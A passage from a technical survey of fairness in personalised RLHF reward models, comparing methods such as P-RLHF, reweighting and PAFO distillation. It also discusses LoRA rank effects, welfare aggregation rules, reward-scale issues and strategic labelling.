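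Liu and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on the five TL;DR labelers with the most comparisons. Dong and colleagues also examined these five and found that the majority vote matched each labeler's choices between 81% and 87% of the time, so none of them has rare preferences.

### Three measures of unfairness

Besides accuracy for the two groups, Zhao and colleagues report three measures based on each user's accuracy, a_u. Below, μ is the average of these accuracies, s is their standard deviation, and N is the number of users.

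| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | s / μ | How widely accuracy varies, relative to its average |
| Gini coefficient | Σ \|a_u − a_v\| / (2 N² μ), summed over all ordered pairs of users | The average difference between two users, relative to twice the average accuracy |
| Slope | β in the fitted line a_u = c + β × (support rate of u) | How much accuracy rises as preferences become more common |

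For two users with accuracies of 90% and 70%, the coefficient of variation is 0.125 and the Gini coefficient is 0.0625. In the published results, the Gini coefficient is always about half the coefficient of variation, so it adds little information. Lower values count as fairer on all three measures.

| Method | Variation, PersonalLLM | Slope, PersonalLLM | Variation, DSP | Slope, DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
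| Pooled model | 0.192 | 0.771 | 0.274 | 0.678 |
| P-RLHF | 0.146 | 0.518 | 0.151 | 0.236 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.143 | 0.459 | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| Reweighting | 0.136 | 0.467 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| PAFO | 0.133 | 0.419 | 0.131 | 0.170 |

The slope is the most useful of the three because only it depends on how rare a person's preferences are. On DSP, a user's support rate is the share of users with the same type. The pooled model's slope of 0.678 corresponds to a 37-point difference between a type that makes up 60% of users and one that makes up 5%, while PAFO's slope corresponds to a 9-point difference.

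Much of the variation in accuracy between users is due to chance, because each user has only 20 test comparisons. If PAFO were equally accurate for every DSP user, the coefficient of variation would still be about 0.118, compared with the reported 0.131. On PersonalLLM, chance alone would produce about 0.080, compared with the reported 0.133, so real differences between users account for more of the variation there.

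The slope can also fall because the model gets worse for the majority. A model that guessed at random for everyone would have a slope of about zero. Reweighting has the lowest slope on DSP partly because its majority accuracy is about 2 points below P-RLHF's.

### Reweighting and penalties

Reweighting multiplies the loss on every minority comparison by a factor w. Zhao and colleagues tried factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If the minority supplies 15% of the comparisons, a factor of 1.3 raises its share of the total weight only to

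1.3 × 0.15 / (1.3 × 0.15 + 0.85) = 18.7%

Giving both groups equal weight would require a factor of about 5.7. Of the three factors, Zhao and colleagues reported the one with the best majority accuracy among those that improved fairness, so the result is a test of very cautious reweighting.

On PersonalLLM, even this raised accuracy for both groups, by 3 points for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. Only the DSP results, where the minority gained 3 points and the majority lost 2, fit Zhao and colleagues' description of existing fairness remedies as trading one group's accuracy for the other's. The 2-point drop is surprisingly large for such a small change in the weights, and some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the paper does not estimate.

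A fairness penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the inequality between users or groups. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs only as a term over user reward distributions. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) uses an explicit version for LoRA training on medical images:

Loss = ordinary loss + λ × (largest accuracy gap between groups)

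Accuracy changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. The method replaces it with the average probability the model assigns to the correct label. For a reward model, this would be the average of σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over a group's comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01. If their penalty resembled this one, a gap of 20 points would add at most 0.002 to a loss that is typically a few tenths, which would explain why the penalty had little effect. The minority gained three correct predictions out of 300 on PersonalLLM and lost eight out of 1,500 on DSP. A stronger penalty might have done better or hurt the majority.

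### Distilling specialists into one model

PAFO, which stands for Pareto fairness optimization, aims for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one group better off and no group worse off. It builds on P-RLHF and also puts a few of the user's earlier preferred answers in the prompt. Training has three steps:

1. Train a model on everyone's comparisons. The majority dominates this training, so the result serves as the majority's specialist.
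2. Continue training a copy on a minority's comparisons to get a specialist for that minority.
3. Copy a minority specialist and train this "student" on everyone's comparisons, using each group's specialist as its teacher.

In the last step, the teacher supplies a probability q_T that the user picks the answer they did pick, and the student supplies its own, q_S. The loss is

α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (cross-entropy between q_T and q_S)

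This is the same as ordinary training with a softer label. The student's target probability for the chosen answer is α + (1 − α) q_T instead of 1, where q_T is the specialist's probability for that answer. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.94 when q_T is 0.88, but only 0.64 when q_T is 0.27. Comparisons therefore influence the student less when the specialist assigns the chosen answer a low probability.

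PAFO is also related to reweighting. Zhao and colleagues show that the distillation part of the update is a weighted sum of the updates that would help each group, plus a remainder. A comparison contributes

(q_T − q_S) / (1 − q_S)

to its group's weight. If the specialist's probability is 0.9, the contribution is 0.75 when the student's is 0.6 and 0.5 when it is 0.8. Groups for which the student is far behind the specialist thus get more weight, and the weights change as the student learns. The proof assumes that the specialist never gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the student does. Otherwise a contribution can be negative, which must happen sometimes with specialists trained on so little data.

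In one of the paper's examples, a DSP user who likes literary answers preferred the one in verse of two replies to a question about job hunting. P-RLHF scored that reply 3.77 points below the rejected one, which implies about a 2% chance that the user would choose it. PAFO scored it 0.66 points above the rejected one, which implies a 66% chance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. When the majority's specialist was the only teacher, accuracy for the minority was 71.33% on PersonalLLM and 69.60% on DSP, hardly better than with P-RLHF. When they kept the minority specialist as the starting point but replaced distillation with further fine-tuning, accuracy was 73.67% and 67.40%, compared with PAFO's 75.00% and 74.47%. PAFO got only four more comparisons right on PersonalLLM but 106 more on DSP, and the DSP result is good evidence that the teachers' probabilities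 help beyond the effect of extra training.

### How much PAFO adds

Converting the percentages back into numbers of correct predictions makes the comparison with reweighting easier to judge.

| Correct predictions | P-RLHF | Reweighting | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, minority (of 300) | 211 | 220 | 225 |
| PersonalLLM, majority (of 1,700) | 1,518 | 1,532 | 1,548 |
| DSP, minority (of 1,500) | 1,045 | 1,091 | 1,117 |
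| DSP, majority (of 8,500) | 6,664 | 6,492 | 6,691 |

For the minority, PAFO gets five more comparisons right than reweighting on PersonalLLM, which could easily be chance, and 26 more on DSP, which is not much more than the sampling error. Only its lead of 199 comparisons for the DSP majority is clearly too large to be sampling error, and that lead exists mainly because reweighting did worse than P-RLHF there. PAFO's majority accuracy on DSP is 78.72%, no higher than the pooled model's 78.76%.

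PAFO is probably somewhat better than the reweighting that Zhao and colleagues tried, especially at protecting the majority's accuracy. We don't know whether it is better than well-tuned reweighting. To find out, Zhao and colleagues would have to plot minority accuracy against majority accuracy for reweighting factors from 1 to about 6 and see whether PAFO lies above that curve. In any case, most of the improvement over the pooled model comes from P-RLHF's user vectors, which raise minority accuracy on DSP by 38 points, while PAFO adds another 5.

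A simpler alternative is to keep both specialists and use the minority's specialist for minority users and P-RLHF for everyone else. The published figures imply the following results:

| | Minority | Majority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 88.65% |
| PersonalLLM, two models | 86.67% | 89.29% | 88.90% |
| DSP, PAFO | 74.47% | 78.72% | 78.08% |
| DSP, two models | 82.73% | 78.40% | 79.05% |

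Two models would be 8 to 12 points more accurate for the minority, but less accurate for the majority by 1.8 points on PersonalLLM and 0.3 on DSP. Zhao and colleagues reject this option because a developer usually doesn't know a user's group when the model is in use, and because several models take more storage and compute. Both objections are weak in their own experiments. The test users are the same people as the training users, so the developer already knows their groups, and the second model could be just another rank-8 adapter. The first objection does apply to new users, but PAFO would have no trained user vector for them either and would have to rely on the earlier answers in the prompt.

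Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not supplement the automatic measures with a human audit and that the method assumes stable preferences. When they varied the share of users treated as the minority between 10% and 20%, PAFO beat P-RLHF for both the minority and the majority each time. But all the users are simulated, so the size of the accuracy gap among real people remains unknown.

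### Whether low-rank training widens the gap

Because every model in these experiments uses LoRA, the adapters could be part of the problem. An adapter with limited capacity might learn common patterns first, because those reduce the loss most. Earlier research gives some reason for concern, since pruning, which removes parts of a network, and private training, which adds noise to protect individual records, can both reduce accuracy more for minorities than for others.

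Das, Romanelli and colleagues (*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, 2024) found such an effect in LoRA. After reducing the number of examples in one group, they trained language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and short statements (SST2). The table shows the difference in accuracy between the groups, in percentage points, when the groups were unequal in size.

| Training | GPT-2, IMDb | GPT-2, SST2 | OPT 1.3B, SST2 |
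|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

Lower ranks clearly go with larger gaps on GPT-2, but rank hardly matters on OPT, a larger model. Full fine-tuning of GPT-2 left larger gaps when the groups were equal in size, although Das and colleagues say that balancing the groups removes the unfairness. Their figures for OPT on IMDb are identical for equal and unequal groups, which suggests a copying error. By default, they trained each model only once.

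Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more broadly and found that neither was consistently fairer. They tested two image models and two seven-billion-parameter language models on tasks that included detecting hate speech, classifying faces and translating. LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning at judging the ages of Black people on the smaller image model, but not on the stronger one. Subgroup size had little effect, and rank had little effect once it was high enough for the task.

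The two studies may disagree because of how well their adapters had learned the task overall. Ding and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning where both performed about equally well, and raised the rank on some tasks to achieve this. An undertrained adapter will do badly on the hardest examples first, and a small group's examples are often among them. The learning rate, the size of each training step, matters here as much as rank. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying unsafe prompts, a better learning rate raised LoRA's average accuracy by 1.9 points to 84.45%. The difference from full fine-tuning's 84.07% is too small to matter. Some of the gap that Das and colleagues attribute to low rank could therefore be due to undertraining.

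Later work gives no clearer answer. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, repeated part of the hate speech experiment at rank 8 and again found similar subgroup accuracy with LoRA and full fine-tuning. In image classification, *LIFT+* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning harms rare classes and recommends training fewer parameters instead. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, use a low-rank correction to help the worst-served group. They aim it at the directions in which a classifier's errors concentrate, and report gains on seven datasets.

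In two speech recognition studies, LoRA training widened the gap between groups. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), LoRA lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 17.7%, but the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' rose from 1.99 to 2.20. In *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025), which concerns language learners, LoRA helped the more proficient speakers but raised the error rate of the least proficient by about 20%. Both results compare LoRA with no fine-tuning. They show that training on pooled data can favour some groups, but full fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

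None of these studies tests reward models. The closest is *BA-DPO* (2026), which trains language models directly on comparisons and checks whether a rank-32 adapter amplifies demographic bias in the data as much as full fine-tuning does. It recommends giving LoRA about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The check uses one random seed and a model with half a billion parameters, and measures bias in the model's output rather than accuracy for different groups of labelers.

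Results from classification may not carry over to preferences. A face has one correct age, so a better classifier can be more accurate for every group. But two groups of labelers can give opposite labels to the same pair of answers, and a shared adapter then has to score those answers differently for each group. That could require more capacity than classification does.

The minority specialists, which are also rank-8 adapters, predicted 87% and 83% of the minority's choices, so an adapter of that rank can represent rare preferences when it doesn't also have to fit the majority's. PAFO's student has to fit both with the same rank, and its minority accuracy is 8 to 12 points lower. This comparison is only indirect evidence about the effect of rank. Training the student at higher ranks, and with full fine-tuning, would show how much of the difference comes from the adapter's limited capacity.

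## From a group's reward model to the behaviour of the trained system

A reward model can rank every pair of answers exactly as a small group would and still lead to a system that serves the group badly. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose a group's true reward scores answer A 2 points above answer B, but the reward model scores it only 0.2 above. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, training on the true reward would produce A 88% of the time, while training on the reward model would produce it only 55% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that two reward functions that rank all answers alike lead to the same policies if the system always gives its highest-scoring answer, but not in general.

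### One system per group, or one for everybody

A developer can train a policy for each group, or use the group's reward model to choose among several answers from a single language model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, suggest fine-tuning one language model per cluster of similar users, because one per user may be impractical. The guarantee Liu and colleagues prove for P-ShareLoRA also concerns separate policies. These designs don't require comparing scores across groups, but the developer must know a user's group whenever the system answers.

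A single policy avoids that requirement but needs a rule for combining the groups' rewards. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrate this with three answers. Half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled comparisons every pair is tied, so a pooled model may pick A or C and leave half the people with nothing. Someone who knows both reward functions can pick B, which gives everyone 0.5. (A system that answers A or C at random also gives everyone 0.5 on average, so B is the only fair choice just for systems that always give the same answer. Zhong and colleagues restrict this part of their analysis to such systems.)

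They also ran a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters. One pooled model weighted every comparison equally, and another gave every group equal total weight. Neither got close to the best policy, however many comparisons the groups supplied. A method that learned a reward for each group from shared features, and combined the rewards afterwards, kept improving with more comparisons. Correcting for unequal amounts of data was not enough in this small synthetic problem, because neither pooled model retained which group held which preferences.

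### Average, minimum and Pareto improvement

The three rules that Zhong and colleagues compare can each choose a different answer:

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.30 | **0.625 + 0.025 = 0.65** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 | 0.45 | **0.36** |
| R | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** | 0.3025 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

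The average favours P, whose lead over Q is the 0.025 in the table. The product favours Q and the minimum favours R.

The argument for maximising average reward across people is that a gain counts the same whoever receives it, so no other rule produces a larger total. *The Sign Estimator* treats this total as the aim of RLHF. A pooled model doesn't reliably maximise it, because it mixes the groups' choices, not their rewards, in proportion to their share of the data, as Chakraborty and colleagues show. Suppose 60% of people pick A with probability 0.85 and the other 40% pick B with probability 0.99. A wins 51% of the pooled comparisons, but B's average reward is 0.8 points higher.

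Maximising the minimum score prevents people from being sacrificed for a larger total, but it allows any loss to the better-off group for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Moving from P to R lowers group 1's score by 0.45 points and raises group 2's by only 0.25. Maximising the product of the scores (Nash welfare) is a compromise that favours low-scoring groups without ignoring the others.

PAFO aims for Pareto improvement, which rules out S because R is better for both groups. This criterion never requires weighing one group's gain against another's loss, but it can't choose among P, Q and R. It also favours the system already in place. If that system gives answer P, no other answer in the table helps group 2 without hurting group 1.

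### Rewards without a common scale

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. If two groups score 0.6 and 0.9, the first is the worse-off group. Adding 0.5 to every score in the first group's reward model raises its 0.6 to 1.1 and makes the second the worse-off group, but it doesn't change any predicted preference.

Such constants raise every answer's average equally, so they don't change which answer has the highest average, but they can change which has the highest product. Adding 2 to every score in the table makes P the winner under the product rule, with 3.0 × 2.3 = 6.90 against 6.86 for Q. The larger the constant, the more closely the product rule follows the average. Zhong and colleagues have to add a constant to keep all rewards positive, and they acknowledge that its size can change the chosen policy.

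The size of the differences is less arbitrary, since the Bradley-Terry model ties it to how consistently people choose. A group that picks its favourite 88% of the time gets twice the difference of one that does so 73% of the time, and therefore counts twice as much in an average. Its members may care more, or they may label more carefully or be more alike.

| Rule | Adding a constant to one group's rewards | Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive number |
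|---|---|---|
| Average | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Minimum | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Product | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Pareto improvement | No effect | No effect |

Published methods handle the problem in different ways:

- Zhong and colleagues use the same constant for every group. They also mention subtracting a baseline from each group's reward before taking the product, which makes the rule immune to both changes in the table but requires someone to choose the baselines.
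- Mukherjee and colleagues use linear rewards without a constant. They add that their results would still hold if a fixed vector were subtracted from the features, as in earlier work. With several groups, however, this subtraction shifts each group's reward by a different amount and can change which group is worst off.
- Park and colleagues measure a user's reward relative to a reference policy, so any constant cancels. They do this when training separate policies, but the same baseline could serve the minimum rule, which would then help the group that has gained least. A group that the reference model already served badly would get no credit for its poor start.
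- *Two is better than one* (2026), which combines two automatic reward signals rather than two groups' rewards, subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation across the answers to a prompt. For groups, this would suit the average. It would not suit the minimum, because every group's mean would be zero by construction.

In the dialogue experiment of Mukherjee and colleagues, which group counts as worst off depends on the rewards used in training and on where each group's score has its zero point. The majority was worst off in the systems they trained on estimated rewards. When they trained with the true scores, the minority was worst off, averaging 0.032 against the majority's 0.442, but adding 0.5 to the minority's scores to move their zero point would put the majority last there too.

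One way to avoid reward scales is to combine choice probabilities. For each pair of answers, Zhong and colleagues average the groups' margins of preference, which always lie between −1 and 1. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. But if two of three groups prefer A as firmly as the third prefers B, this policy always answers A.

### What it costs to find the worst-off group

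A method that trains for whichever group seems worst off may pick the wrong one. A theorem by Mukherjee and colleagues gives a number of comparisons that is enough to prevent this. Apart from other factors, it grows as

( (log |Y| + 2) / Δ )⁴

where |Y| is the number of possible answers and Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the nearest other group. Halving the gap multiplies the requirement by 16, and for small gaps there is a further logarithmic factor. The theorem does not show that so many labels are necessary.

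Δ is the difference between two groups' entropies, not between their rewards. For each group, Mukherjee and colleagues take the policy that would be best for that group alone and compute its entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible answers. They justify using entropy with a lemma that the worst-off group has the highest entropy.

The lemma can't be true in general. Take two groups with identical rewards, except that the second group's are 0.5 lower for every answer. Their best policies and entropies are the same, but the second group is always worst off. The proof misses this because it drops a term that differs between groups and contains exactly this constant. (Linear rewards don't rule out the example, since one feature may have the same value for every answer.)

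The fourth power is probably too pessimistic as well. In the proof, the error in the estimated reward and the KL divergence between the estimated and true best policies both fall as 1/√n. The error in the entropy depends on the square root of that divergence, so it falls only as n^(−1/4). But Hoeffding's lemma bounds the divergence by the square of the largest reward error. With that bound, the requirement grows roughly as 1/Δ².

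A developer may not need to identify the worst-off group. If every group's average reward is known to within 0.01, the minimum is also accurate to within 0.01, even if the lowest estimate belongs to the wrong group. Confusing two nearly tied groups therefore does little harm. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound for the minimum rule that has the same form as their bound for the average, with no extra term for near ties.

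Mukherjee et al.'s theorem also assumes linear rewards, known groups and the earlier Lemma 3.3, which says that everyone's labels reduce every group's error. Park et al. and Zhong et al. both prove lower bounds that cast doubt on that lemma. In the hardest cases, the loss is at least proportional to √(k/n_g), where k is the number of weights per group and n_g is the group's number of labels, so other groups' labels can't replace a group's own. Zhong et al.'s upper bound doesn't cover low-data groups either, because it requires each group to have many more comparisons than the model has features.

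### Pessimism and timid policies

Training favours answers with high scores, and some of those scores are too high. Suppose a developer generates 16 equally good answers and picks the one with the highest score. If the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the chosen answer's score is too high by about 1.8s on average. Since s typically shrinks as 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of labels from the group, this average error would be ten times as large with 100 labels as with 10,000.

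This is a reason to expect policies to exploit a small group's reward model more, but it is not a measurement of that effect. Mukherjee and colleagues cite theoretical work in which relying on plain estimates can lead to an unbounded loss. For their own experiments, they report the trained systems' true scores but not how far the reward models overrated the answers.

Pessimistic training reduces the risk by judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. In the linear case, this amounts to

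estimated reward − η × (how unlike the compared answers this answer is)

With a separate model for each group, η grows as n_g shrinks. Suppose an unusual answer has an estimated reward of 1.2 with a margin of 0.8, and an ordinary one has 0.7 with a margin of 0.1. Subtracting the margins gives pessimistic rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy gives the ordinary answer. With 16 times as many labels, the margins shrink to a quarter, the pessimistic rewards become 1.0 and 0.675, and the policy gives the unusual answer.

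Pessimism makes the policy for a group with few labels more conservative. In Park and colleagues' version, a policy has to outperform the reference policy under the least favourable plausible reward function, so a group with almost no labels will tend to keep the reference policy's behaviour. This protects the group from noise, but if the reference policy already reflects majority tastes, the group gains little from having its own reward model.

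When all groups share one policy, the effect depends on how the method sets the margins. SharedRep-RLHF subtracts the same amount from every group's reward, whether the group has 100 labels or 9,900. Separate margins can give a low-data group priority under the minimum rule. If the low-data group has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a margin of 0.5, its pessimistic reward is 0.4. Another group with an estimated reward of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1 has a pessimistic reward of 0.5, so training prioritises the low-data group. Zhong and colleagues extend their bounds to groups with unequal numbers of labels by using the smallest number for all of them. If the margins follow the same rule, one group with 100 labels makes the policy more cautious for everyone.

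### Who defines the groups

Zhong and colleagues take the list of groups and their weights as given. Park and colleagues also consider having an algorithm cluster users based on their comparisons. Their clustering objective counts every user equally, so with too few clusters it will tend to merge a small group into a larger one, because the poor fit affects few people.

How the groups are defined can change which policy is chosen. Splitting group 1 in the earlier table into two identical groups changes the product rule's choice from Q to P, because the same preferences now count twice. The minimum rule still picks R, but under that rule, recognising one tiny group with extreme preferences can change the policy for everybody.

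Social choice theory offers no neutral solution. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Numerical rewards avoid the theorem only if they are comparable between people, and preference comparisons alone can't ensure that. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proves similar impossibility results for decisions based on a finite sample of people and issues.

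### Unknown or private membership

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer observes each labeler's group and that labelers don't change groups. They list uncertain and overlapping membership as an open problem. Overlap is common, since the same person can belong to national, religious and professional groups that want different things.

A single policy is better for privacy because it requires group membership only for the training data, whereas separate policies require it for every user. Inferring users' tastes from a few comparisons avoids asking them directly, but the inferred weights may reveal the trait they wanted to keep private. If nobody records membership, the developer can't check whether the group is served well.

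### Strategic labelling

People who know that a developer will combine their answers with others' have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five labelers each state how strongly they favour answer A, and the developer takes the average. Four say 30%, and the fifth's true preference is 60%. If the fifth reports this honestly, the average is 36%, but reporting 100% raises it to 44%, which is closer to the 60% they want.

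Park and colleagues propose charging labelers an amount that depends on their reports, set so that each labeler does best by reporting honestly. Their proof assumes that labelers care about this charge and about how far the combined opinion is from their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that labelers care about the final policy instead, and studies data that developers have already collected. Zhong and colleagues say this paper shows that methods for combining groups' rewards, including their own, may not be safe from manipulation, and that encouraging honesty can reduce collective welfare.

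Small groups are more vulnerable because, in a group of five labelers, each one controls a fifth of the data. Giving them extra protection also encourages outsiders to claim membership, and these claims are hard to check when membership is private.

### Preferences a system should not serve

Zhong and colleagues also leave others to decide which preferences are admissible. This decision is urgent under the minimum rule because a group that wants harmful answers will get a low reward from any safe system. That group may then count as the worst off, and the system would be trained to satisfy it. Averaging limits such a group's influence if groups are weighted by size, and requiring Pareto improvements rules out changes that make other groups worse off.

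Mukherjee and colleagues' dialogue experiment contains a mild case, because its minority gives no weight to harmlessness. When the minority's share is 1%, the changes in the two groups' scores imply that sharing lowered the average harmlessness score by about 0.32. The result still counts as an improvement by the paper's main measure, which is the minority's score.

A developer could first discard answers that fail a standard of harmlessness, then combine the groups' rewards for the rest. The standard would have to come from outside the comparisons, because training fits a preference for dangerous instructions in the same way as a preference for short answers.
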